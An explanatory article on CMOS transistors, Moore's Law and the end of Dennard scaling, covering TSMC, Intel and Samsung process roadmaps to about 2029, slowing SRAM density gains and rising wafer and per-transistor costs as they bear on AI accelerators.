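# Moore's Law, CMOS scaling and the hardware behind AI agents

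## What are CMOS, Moore's Law and Dennard scaling?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a digital chip consists almost entirely of transistors and the wires between them. Nearly all digital chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), a circuit technology that pairs two kinds of transistor so that little current flows except when they switch. Dennard scaling is the rule that transistors use proportionally less power as they shrink. While it held, until about 2005, a chip could carry twice as many transistors without running hotter. Together the two trends made computers cheaper, faster and more efficient for decades. AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, run mostly on chips designed after Dennard scaling ended.

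### A switch and a pair of switches

In a CMOS transistor, current can flow between two terminals through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, lies over the channel with a thin insulating layer in between, and the voltage on the gate determines whether the channel conducts. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is above a certain level, called the threshold voltage, while a p-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is low.

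The simplest CMOS circuit is the inverter, which turns a 1 (a voltage near that of the power supply) into a 0 (a voltage near ground) and vice versa. A p-type transistor connects the output to the supply, an n-type transistor connects the output to ground, and one input wire runs to the gates of both. When the input is high, only the n-type transistor conducts, and the output falls to 0. When the input is low, only the p-type transistor conducts, and the output rises to 1. While the input is steady, one transistor is always off, so there is no path from supply to ground and current flows only when the output changes. Designers extend this arrangement to build adders, memory cells and whole processors.

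CMOS dates from 1963, but the dominant chips of the late 1970s used only n-type transistors, according to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. Circuits on those chips drew current even when they weren't switching. As the chips grew, their power rose from about one watt to more than ten, and in the 1980s manufacturers switched to CMOS. A CMOS circuit drew as much current at its peak, but only for about a twentieth of each clock cycle, and a CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a comparable older chip.

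### Where the power goes

Engineers describe the power of a CMOS chip with a short equation:

P = αCV²f + VI

The first term is switching power and the second is leakage power. C is the chip's capacitance, meaning how much charge its gates and wires hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. The activity factor, α, is the average fraction of the capacitance that charges in one cycle. It is usually small because most of a chip doesn't switch in any given cycle. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) used 10% in its model. I is the leakage current, which flows through transistors that are supposed to be off.

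Switching energy depends on the square of the supply voltage. To charge a capacitance C to a voltage V, the supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, which takes an energy of CV². Half of this energy turns to heat as the output charges and the other half as it discharges. Because the voltage is squared, cutting it by 30% roughly halves the energy of every switching event.

### Moore's papers of 1965 and 1975

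Gordon Moore published the first version of his observation in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), when he was research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so the cost per component at first falls almost in proportion. But larger circuits fail more often in manufacture, and past a certain size these failures push the cost per component up again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

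Moore wrote that the "complexity for minimum component costs" doubled every year. His original law was therefore as much about cost as about the number of components, and a chip with twice the transistors at twice the price would not have satisfied it. He drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law. He also addressed the worry about heat, arguing that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, nine years before anyone published the full scaling rules.

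The forecast had held up well ten years later, when Moore, by then at Intel, broke down the sources of the growth in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Complexity had risen roughly 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly packing components closer together and wasting less area on isolation and wiring, so cleverness contributed more than shrinking in the early years. Moore saw no reason for the trends in chip area and line width to change, but he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures for chip area and line width support this, since 640-fold growth in 16 years is a doubling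 every 1.7 years.

The revised rate lasted, with Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) estimating in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the number of transistors on microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006. They note that this was partly because engineers used the law as a target. They also point out that Moore never said computing performance doubles every 18 months, although this is the popular version of his law. More transistors do not by themselves make a computer faster, and the speed gains came from how each transistor changed as it shrank.

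### One shrink under Dennard's rules

If engineers kept adding transistors to a chip and each one gave off as much heat as before, the chip would eventually melt. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) gives this as the reason Moore's law depends on Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and five co-authors described a way to avoid the problem in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltages by the same factor, the electric field inside it stays the same and its other properties improve predictably. The usual factor was about 0.7 per generation, which roughly halves a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit in the same space.

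| Quantity | Multiplied by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 0.7 | The shrink itself |
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | Gate area falls to 0.49, but the insulator is thinner by 0.7 |
| Supply and threshold voltage | 0.7 | Keeps the electric field constant |
| Switching delay | 0.7 | The charge to move falls to 0.49, the current only to 0.7 |
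| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1 ÷ 0.7 |
| Energy per switching event | 0.34 | Capacitance × voltage squared |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | Energy per event × frequency |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 0.49 ÷ 0.49 |

The most important row is the bottom one, which the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) derives from the power equation. Each unit of area holds twice as many gates, each with 0.7 times the capacitance, running at 1.4 times the frequency, with the square of the voltage halved. The product of these factors is 1, so power per unit of area stays the same. A manufacturer could therefore keep a chip the same size, double its transistors and raise its clock speed by 40%, while its power and cost stayed about the same. The new chip performed nearly three times as many switching events per second on the same power, and existing programs ran faster on it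 without changes.

In practice, chips stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four generations, to remain compatible with the equipment around them. The power saved by moving to CMOS made this possible. The supply voltage then fell roughly in step with the smallest feature size, to about 1.3 volts in the 130-nanometre generation. Even so, Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold, so chips were already running hot when the voltage stopped falling. The main cause was that designers roughly doubled the clock frequency in each generation, well beyond the 40% increase that smaller transistors provided. One way they did this was to break the processor's work into shorter stages.

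### Why the supply voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall with the supply voltage. But a transistor below its threshold is not completely off. Some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the channel, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Thermal energy depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. Dennard noted this limit in 1974, when transistors were still far from reaching it.

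According to Dennard and colleagues, lowering the threshold voltage by about 0.1 volts in a hot chip increases leakage tenfold. At that rate, a single ordinary shrink that took the threshold from 0.3 to 0.21 volts would multiply the leakage by about eight.

Lowering only the supply voltage slows a transistor, which switches quickly only when the supply is well above the threshold voltage. Designers therefore choose the supply and threshold voltages together to get the required speed for the least total power. Horowitz and colleagues report that, at this optimum, leakage power is about 30% of switching power. High-performance chips reached the optimum with the 90-nanometre generation, at supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Dennard and his co-authors concluded that lowering both voltages further would have raised the total power for a given performance. Thinning the gate insulator, another part of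 the scaling recipe, was also nearing its limit because electrons had begun to tunnel through it.

With the voltage fixed, the product that used to equal 1 becomes 2 × 0.7 × 1.4, or about 2. So each further shrink doubles the heat from each square millimetre if the clock speed keeps rising as before.

### Flat clocks, many cores and dark silicon

Designers stopped raising clock speeds. Intel cancelled two processor designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, and general-purpose processors have since stayed at a few gigahertz. This solved only part of the problem, because each new generation still fits twice as many transistors in the same area, each with 0.7 times the capacitance. At a constant voltage and clock speed, power density therefore rises by 40% if all the transistors stay as busy as before. On a fixed power budget, the share of a chip that can work at full rate at any one time then drops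 by about 30% per generation. Engineers call the part that must stay switched off dark silicon. In 2011 several research groups projected that it could reach 50 to 80% of a chip at the 8-nanometre node, depending on the design, the cooling and the workload.

Transistors were still getting smaller, however, and chipmakers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Two cores running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed, and each can run at a lower voltage because it has more time per operation. By the power equation, if half speed permits a voltage 30% lower, the pair needs half the power. Dennard and his co-authors projected that moving from the 65- to the 32-nanometre generation could give a chip four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, with no increase in total power, if the voltage came down modestly.

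Extra cores speed up a program only if its work can be divided among them. A program that consists of one long chain of steps gains nothing from a second core. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) cites estimates that the performance of general-purpose processors doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every 2 years from 2003 to 2010, and that by the late 2010s the expected doubling time was 20 years.

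Gains in energy efficiency also slowed, though much less. Koomey and colleagues had measured efficiency for computers from the ENIAC of 1946 to the models of 2009, dividing the number of computations a machine could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. The trend began before the microchip, and in the vacuum-tube era the doubling time was 1.35 years. In 2016, Samuel Naffziger and Jonathan Koomey reported in Electronic Design that efficiency at peak output had doubled only roughly every 2.6 years since about 2000. They calculated that doubling every year and a half gives a 100-fold gain per decade, while doubling every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain.

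Later measurements confirm the slowdown but differ on the exact rate. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that efficiency doubled every 2.29 years across 9,682 supercomputers ranked between 2008 and 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the efficiency of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 2.4 years. AI chips alone have improved faster. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), the energy that Nvidia's data-centre chips need for a fixed amount of 16-bit arithmetic, based on their rated figures, fell by about 31% a year from 2016 to 2024, halving every 1.9 years. Some of that improvement came from new circuits for matrix arithmetic, such as tensor cores, rather than from better transistors. Koomey's law slowed because of the CMOS transistor's threshold voltage. All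 these machines still use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit of information.

### Why parallel chips suited neural networks

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Computing a whole layer amounts to multiplying two large tables of numbers, called matrices. No entry in the result depends on any other, so thousands of small arithmetic circuits can compute entries at the same time, and none of them needs to be especially fast. Few important kinds of computation suit chips made after 2005 as well.

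Dean traces many of the ideas behind neural networks to the 1960s through the 1990s, when computers could handle only very small networks. Two more decades of Moore's Law made larger networks practical, as did the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many arithmetic circuits that engineers had developed for drawing images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an annual image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16%. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had used hand-designed methods and had error rates above 25%. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant used neural networks.

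Google designed a specialised chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), after its researchers roughly calculated that running a much better speech recogniser for all their users on ordinary processors would mean doubling the number of computers in the company's data centres. Dean argues that such hardware makes sense because neural networks tolerate low-precision numbers, rely on a handful of operations, and don't need the complex circuitry that general-purpose processors use to predict what a program will do next. Designers can use the area and power this saves for multipliers. The first TPU had 65,536 of them, working on 8-bit integers, and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the processors and GPUs of its day. At one doubling every 2.6 years, general progress would have taken 13 to 16 years to deliver the same gain. However, designers could make this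 gain in full only once, and only for this kind of work.

GPUs and TPUs are the main examples of accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Engineers rate their speed in FLOP/s. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a chip can perform per second. The rating is a peak, and real programs reach only part of it. A group of 1,024 connected third-generation Google TPUs had a combined peak of more than 100 petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁷ operations per second.

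An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reads their results before continuing. In current agents, a very large neural network called a language model produces each step, so longer tasks require more matrix arithmetic on accelerators.

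## Are transistors still shrinking, and how fast?

Transistors are still shrinking, but far more slowly than Moore's Law requires. At the pace of the latest published plans, the number of transistors per square millimetre will take nine to ten years to double instead of two. Most of the evidence comes from TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest of the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. It manufactures most AI accelerators, and for each new generation it states how much denser, faster and more efficient its circuits have become. These figures come from the seller, and the gains in finished products can be smaller.

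### What a node name means

A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing, such as TSMC's N3 or N2. Until the 1990s the name gave a real length, usually that of the transistor's gate, so a 350-nanometre process made gates about 350 nanometres long. Today the numbers only identify generations, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* explains. In its 2019 blog post *Moore's Law is not Dead*, TSMC said a typical gate was about 20 nanometres long, at a time when it was preparing its "5-nanometre" node.

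Below 2 nanometres, process names switch to angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre. TSMC's A14 and Intel's 14A are therefore both "1.4-nanometre" processes, though the technologies differ.

The names also exaggerate the progress. If they were lengths, the step from N2 to A14 would double the density, since (2 ÷ 1.4)² is about 2, but TSMC expects a gain of a little over 20%. The step from N16 to N7 would be a fivefold gain, but TSMC reports a threefold one.

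### From flat channels to nanosheets

In the older, planar transistor, the gate lies on top of a flat channel. As the channel gets shorter, the voltage on the terminal at one end starts to draw electrons from the other end through the deeper silicon, where the gate has little control. The transistor then leaks current even when it is supposed to be off, in addition to the thermal leakage that stopped supply voltages from falling.

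The FinFET reduces this leakage by making the channel a thin vertical fin. The gate covers the fin on three sides, so no part of the channel is far from the gate. Intel sold the first such chips in 2012, and TSMC began trial production of its first FinFET node, N16, in 2013. TSMC kept the design for a decade, through N3.

A fin still has one side that the gate doesn't touch. To keep control as gates became shorter, manufacturers had to make the fins thinner, but very thin fins are hard to make and carry less current. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of several horizontal silicon nanosheets, and the gate fills the gaps between them so that it surrounds each one. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025), this should lower leakage and improve performance. Designers can also make the nanosheets wider where a circuit needs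 speed and narrower where it needs to save power, whereas they can adjust a FinFET's strength only by adding or removing whole fins.

Both changes let manufacturers shorten the gate without losing control of the channel. Thermal leakage remains, so the supply voltage has fallen only slowly since 2005.

### Finer printing and power from behind

Manufacturers print circuits with light. A scanner projects the pattern of one layer from a master plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer that has a light-sensitive coating. The finest line it can print is proportional to the wavelength of the light. For years the industry used ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, which prints lines down to about 38 nanometres in one exposure. To print finer lines, manufacturers had to split a layer between two or more masks and align the exposures almost perfectly. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength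 of 13.5 nanometres and prints lines of about 13 nanometres in one exposure. Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. TSMC first used EUV in volume production for N7+, a variant of N7, and says that using fewer masks simplified the process and reduced the number of faulty chips. A more expensive version, called High-NA EUV, prints even finer lines, but TSMC has no node planned before 2030 that needs it.

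Power delivery is the other recent change. A chip has a stack of wiring layers above its transistors, and until recently signals and power shared them. Power entered at the top and lost voltage as it passed down through increasingly narrow wires, so designers had to supply more voltage than the transistors needed. This raised energy use disproportionately, because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. With backside power delivery, the manufacturer thins the wafer from behind and runs the power wires beneath the transistors, leaving the front free for signals. A16 will be TSMC's first node with this feature. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) describes A16 as essentially N2P, an improved N2, with its power wiring moved, so most of the gain comes from better wiring rather than smaller transistors. The method requires extra design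 work and mainly helps large chips that draw a lot of power. According to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图*, demand for it currently comes only from AI chips, and Nvidia is reportedly the first customer.

### TSMC's figures, node by node

The table gives TSMC's own comparisons. A designer can use the new transistors to get the speed gain at the same power, the power saving beside it at the same speed, or some of each. "Logic" means circuits that compute. "Mixed" is TSMC's measure for a whole chip, which Tom's Hardware gives as 50% logic, 30% SRAM (fast memory on the processor chip) and 20% analogue circuits.

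| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | 2022 (first N3 version) | N5 | Logic 1.6× | About +20% | More than −30% |
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E | Logic up to 1.2×, mixed 1.15× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | Mixed 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | Logic 1.23×, mixed 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
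| A13 | 2029 | A14 | About 1.06× | No figure | No figure |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | Higher, no figure | Higher, no figure | Lower, no figure |

The rows have different baselines, so they cannot simply be multiplied together. A16 and A14 branch separately from the N2 family. A14 has smaller transistors but takes its power from the front, and A12 will add backside power to it. A13 shrinks every length in A14 by 3%, which saves 6% of the area, and TSMC (2026) says that customers can move their designs to it unchanged. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC now intends to offer a new node every year for phones and personal computers, and every two years for AI and other heavy computing. The nodes for AI chips are therefore A16 and then A12.

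TSMC has also compared A14 with N2P, which is 5% faster than N2 and follows the same design rules. According to Schilling's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, TSMC told a forum in Munich in November 2026 that A14 would be 25% denser than N2P and would either be 14% faster or use 23% less power. The density figure is consistent with TSMC's earlier comparison with N2. The speed figure is higher than expected, because a node 15% faster than N2 should be only about 10% faster than N2P (1.15 ÷ 1.05). TSMC may have raised its target or measured a different circuit, but a difference of a few percentage points between two nodes means little in either case.

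Announced production dates can also slip. TSMC (2024) first announced A16 for production in 2026. The process was due to be ready that year, but Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, told reporters that volume production would begin in 2027 because it depends on customers' products. New nodes also take time to be widely adopted. N2 entered production in late 2025, and it accounted for 8% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

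### The pace per year

N2 went into production in late 2025, and A14 is due to follow in 2028, about three years later. A density gain of 23 to 25% over that time is 7 to 8% a year, which would double density in nine to ten years. Moore's Law implies 41% a year. Even if A14 went into production at the start of 2028, the rate would be only about 10%.

Scaling has been slowing for a decade. The threefold gain from N16 to N7 works out to about 25% a year, even counting from N16's trial production in 2013 to N7's volume production in 2018. From N5 in 2020 to N2 in late 2025, TSMC's logic density gains of 1.6 and 1.2 times multiply to 1.92, or about 13% a year. N2 and A14 each add much less logic density than N3E did, and new nodes also take longer to arrive. TSMC started volume production of N7, N5 and N3 two years apart, in 2018, 2020 and 2022, but took about three years to reach N2 and expects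 A14 to take about as long.

Energy efficiency is improving somewhat faster than density. If a circuit needs 25 to 30% less power for the same work every three years, the work done per unit of energy rises by 10 to 13% a year and doubles in six to seven years. That is still slow compared with Dennard scaling, under which each shrink cut the energy per switching event by two-thirds.

TSMC has a higher target for AI chips. IT之家 reports that the company expects A12 to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, the current version of N3. N3P entered production in late 2024, so this would be a gain of about 18% a year, part of it from backside power.

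A14 also shows how the heat problem has changed since 2005. Designers can now make a chip denser without making it run hotter, but only if they give up the extra speed the new process offers. A14 will fit 23% more logic into each square millimetre than N2. If designers keep the clock speed the same and take the full power saving, the heat from each square millimetre falls by 8 to 14%. If they take the full speed gain instead, it rises by 23%.

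### Why on-chip memory has lagged

A processor keeps the numbers it is working on in SRAM, the fastest type of memory. Each SRAM cell stores one bit using six transistors. Four form two inverters connected in a ring, so each inverter's output holds the other's input steady. The remaining two connect the ring to the wires used to read and write the bit.

SRAM density has grown much more slowly than logic density. Schilling puts TSMC's SRAM density gains at 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2, with a 28% gain expected at A14.

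| | N5 to N2 (2020 to late 2025) | N2 to A14 (late 2025 to 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic density | 1.92×, about 13% a year | 1.23×, about 7% a year |
| SRAM density | 1.18×, about 3% a year | 1.28×, about 9% a year |

The memory cell did not shrink between N5 and N2, staying at about 0.021 square micrometres through all three generations, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026). A square millimetre filled only with these cells would hold 47.6 million bits. *Logic*, TSMC's page of research summaries, gives N2's actual density as about 38 million bits per square millimetre, so the cells take up about 80% of the memory's area and the circuits that select and read them take up the rest. Dividing out the gains of 11% and 6% gives a share of about 68% at N5. TSMC made its memory denser by shrinking the circuits around the cells, and that source of improvement will soon run out.

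SRAM cells stopped shrinking partly because much of the gain in logic came from simpler layouts, with fewer fins in each transistor and fewer wires crossing each block. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor and nothing left to remove. Random variation between transistors of the same design is another obstacle, and it grows as they get smaller. A slightly weak transistor makes a logic circuit a little slow, but a mismatched pair in a memory cell can make the cell lose its bit when the chip reads it. A chip has billions of cells, so even a very low failure rate would produce too many faulty ones.

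This affects accelerators more than most chips, because some of them contain a lot of SRAM. Bug.hr's *Samsung najavio prelazak na 1,4-nanometarski proizvodni proces* describes an accelerator with more than 500 megabytes of SRAM, developed by Samsung and the chip company Groq. At TSMC's densities, 500 megabytes would cover about 125 square millimetres on N5, 105 on N2 and 83 on A14. A standard scanner can print a chip of up to about 860 square millimetres in one exposure.

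A14 is expected to shrink the memory cell to less than 0.017 square micrometres, which would be the first real shrink since N5. TSMC gave some evidence that this will work at a forum in Taiwan in May 2026, where it said that more than 80% of its 256-megabit test memories on A14 were good, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電技術論壇／袁立本揭A13、CoWoS、矽光子最新進展* (2026). But a report in late 2024 expected a cell of about this size at N2, and it did not appear there, according to Comptoir Hardware.

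### Intel and Samsung

TSMC's two main rivals, Intel and Samsung, have announced nodes of the same class, and neither is clearly ahead of it in density.

| | TSMC | Intel | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate-all-around node | N2, late 2025 | 18A, late 2025 | 3 nm, 2022 |
| First backside power | A16, 2027 | 18A, late 2025 | SF2Z, 2027 |
| "1.4-nanometre" node | A14, 2028 | 14A, 2028 | SF1.4, 2029 |

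Intel introduced gate-all-around transistors and backside power together in its 18A node, more than a year before TSMC plans to have both in volume production. Intel's next node, 14A, will connect the power wires directly to the transistors' terminals, without the intermediate links that 18A needs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* reports that Intel expects trial production in the second half of 2027 and mass production in 2028. Intel claims 14A will be 15 to 20% faster than 18A at the same power, or use 25 to 35% less power at the same speed.

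Those percentages are higher than TSMC's for A14, but an Intel executive has said only that 14A's performance will be "within 5%" of A14's, without saying whether it will be higher or lower. Tom's Hardware's *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14* adds that Intel's recent nodes have trailed TSMC's in density while staying competitive in speed or power. It attributes this largely to Intel's focus on fast general-purpose processors and its use of its own factories, which offset the cost of larger chips. Processors made on 18A and N2 reach top clock speeds of 5.1 and 5.0 gigahertz, respectively. In 2025 Intel put 14A's density at about 1.3 times that of 18A. Intel's 18A memory cell measures 0.021 square micrometres, the size TSMC reached with N5 in 2020.

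Samsung was the first to sell gate-all-around chips but has since slowed down. It has moved its 1.4-nanometre node from 2027 to 2029 and will use the time to refine its 2-nanometre family, SF2. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029* (2026) attributes the delay to a wish to make SF2 more competitive in output and share of working chips, partly because Samsung has agreed to make processors for Tesla until 2033. The Korea Times' *Samsung expects its foundry customers to quadruple by 2029* (2026) also gives 2029 for the 1.4-nanometre process, and 2028 for the third generation of the 2-nanometre one. Backside power is due in 2027 with a variant called SF2Z, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026).

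Samsung claims that SF2P, the second version of its 2-nanometre process, runs 15% faster than the first or uses up to 26% less power. Bug.hr reports that Samsung attributes more than half of this improvement to developing the circuit layouts and the manufacturing process together, which engineers call design-technology co-optimisation. TSMC relies on it too, for example in N2U, a 2028 version of N2 that is only 2 to 3% denser than N2P. In 1975, Moore thought that gains from this kind of cleverness were nearly used up.

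### Stacking the two kinds of transistor

The n-type and p-type transistors in a CMOS circuit have always sat side by side. The complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, so a pair such as an inverter takes up little more chip area than a single transistor. TSMC, Samsung and IBM have published research on it.

Stacking transistors saves less than the theoretical half of the area, because the lower transistor's connections need room to pass the upper one. 聯合新聞網 reports that TSMC's CFET memory cells are about 30% smaller than its present nanosheet cells, which makes them 1.43 times as dense. That gain would take about one year under Moore's Law and about five years at the present rate for logic.

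TSMC has made a working six-transistor memory cell this way, the smallest of its type, according to 大原 (2026), *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露! Forksheetスキップの背景と、世界最小6T SRAM実証で見えた2030年への布石*. The company had earlier described an intermediate step, the forksheet, in which an insulating wall lets the two transistors stand closer together. It now seems to plan to skip this step, perhaps because it saves little space and is difficult to build. CFETs would come after A12, which puts them in the 2030s. TSMC is still a long way from a factory process that makes billions of these cells on every chip.

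### Is Moore's Law dead?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared Moore's Law dead in September 2022, when reporters asked him about the high prices of new graphics cards. He said the cost of a given level of performance no longer halved every year and a half. Within a week Pat Gelsinger, then the chief executive of Intel, replied that the law was alive and well, and that by 2030 a single package, an assembly that joins several chips into one component, would hold a trillion transistors. Both men had a commercial interest in the answer, since Huang was defending his prices and Gelsinger was promoting Intel's factories. They were also using different measures, cost for Huang and the number of transistors in a package for Gelsinger.

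TSMC used another measure in its 2019 post, arguing that "Moore's Law is about density". It said some people confuse the law with a doubling of performance every two years from the same chip area, which for decades came largely from rising clock speeds. TSMC was right that density would keep rising, as it has with N5, N3 and N2. However, the post defines the law as a doubling about every two years, and no recent TSMC node comes close to that rate, so the law no longer holds for density.

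Moore's Law holds up best when transistors are counted per package rather than per chip. In TSMC's largest current package, the base that holds the chips has 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and the company plans to reach 14 times in 2028. If the total chip area grows in proportion, the number of transistors per package would rise 2.5-fold in about two years, enough to satisfy the law even if transistors don't shrink. Moore also counted larger chips among the sources of growth up to 1975, but those chips lowered the cost of each component because manufacturers were learning to make big chips with fewer faults. Adding chips to a package raises its cost roughly in line with the extra silicon, so it does little to lower the cost of each transistor.

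Moore's original definition also included cost. According to TSMC's post, a chip's cost is proportional to its area, so denser chips should have cheaper transistors. This assumes that the price of a finished wafer stays the same. At A14's density gain, a 23 to 25% increase in wafer price would cancel the saving on logic.

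## Are transistors still getting cheaper?

Transistors are no longer getting cheaper at the newest nodes and are probably getting more expensive. TSMC does not publish its prices, so the evidence is press reports and analysts' estimates. Most of these imply that since N5 the price of a wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, has risen faster than the number of transistors on it. The sources differ on when the long fall in cost per transistor ended.

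### From wafer price to transistor price

The cost of a transistor depends on three numbers:

cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (good dies per wafer × transistors per die)

A die is a single chip cut from the wafer. A speck of dust or a misprinted line can ruin a die, and the share of dies that work is called the yield. Large dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and average one per ten square centimetres, about 90% of one-square-centimetre dies are free of defects, compared with about 45% of eight-square-centimetre dies.

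Nvidia's B200 accelerator has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, made on a process from TSMC's N5 family. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the price of a wafer at $17,000 and the most likely yield at 60%. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for just over 60 such dies. At that yield about 38 work, so each working die costs about $450 and the pair about $900. At a yield of 40%, each would cost about $675.

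### What a wafer costs

Most of the prices below come from HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, which draws on Tom's Hardware and the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. The lowest N5 price comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, and the highest comes from Epoch AI. The higher range for N3 comes from TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025).

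| Process | Reported price per wafer |
|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | $2,000 |
| 28 nm (2014) | $3,000 |
| N7 (2018) | $10,000 |
| N5 family (from 2020) | $15,000–17,000 |
| N3 family | $18,000–20,000, or $25,000–27,000 |
| N2 | About $30,000 |
| A16 | Up to $45,000 |

Large customers pay less than small ones, so even an accurate wafer price is only typical. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) has a firmer basis than leaks because its estimates come from a cost model, a database of factories and TSMC's accounts, but TechInsights sells the detailed results to subscribers.

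At the lower N3 prices, moving to N2 raises the price of a wafer by 50 to 67%. N2 fits about 15% more transistors into the same area of a typical chip. If yields are equal, the price per transistor rises by 30% (1.5 ÷ 1.15) to 45% (1.67 ÷ 1.15). New processes usually start with lower yields, which would make the early increase larger.

At TechNode's N3 prices, the wafer price rises by only 11 to 20%, and the price per transistor changes by between −3% and +4%. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) also supports the smaller increase. The two accounts agree on the price of N2 but not N3. TSMC's annual price rises are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even at 9% a year, N3 would have taken three and a half years to go from $18,500 to $25,000.

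Comparing N2 with N5 avoids the disputed figure. From N5 to N2, the wafer price rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2, while the density of a typical chip rose by a factor of about 1.5, so the price per transistor rose by roughly 20 to 35%. The factor of 1.5 combines N2's 15% gain with a 30% gain from N5 to N3E, which *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) gives for a chip that mixes logic, memory and analogue circuits. For a chip made only of logic, the price per transistor would have stayed about the same, because logic density rose 1.92-fold.

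A16 looks worse on this measure. A 50% higher wafer price for 7 to 10% more density would raise the price per transistor by 36 to 40%. This is the least certain figure, because TSMC won't make A16 in volume until 2027.

### When the fall ended

For decades, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year, according to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018). Processing a wafer became more expensive at each node, but occasional moves to larger wafers brought the cost per square centimetre back down. That cost stayed nearly constant, so a transistor's cost halved at each node along with its area. That is a fall of 21% a year when nodes arrived every three years and almost 30% when they arrived every two. The last move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. Intel had expected 450-millimetre wafers at its 22-nanometre node in 2012, but the industry never adopted them.

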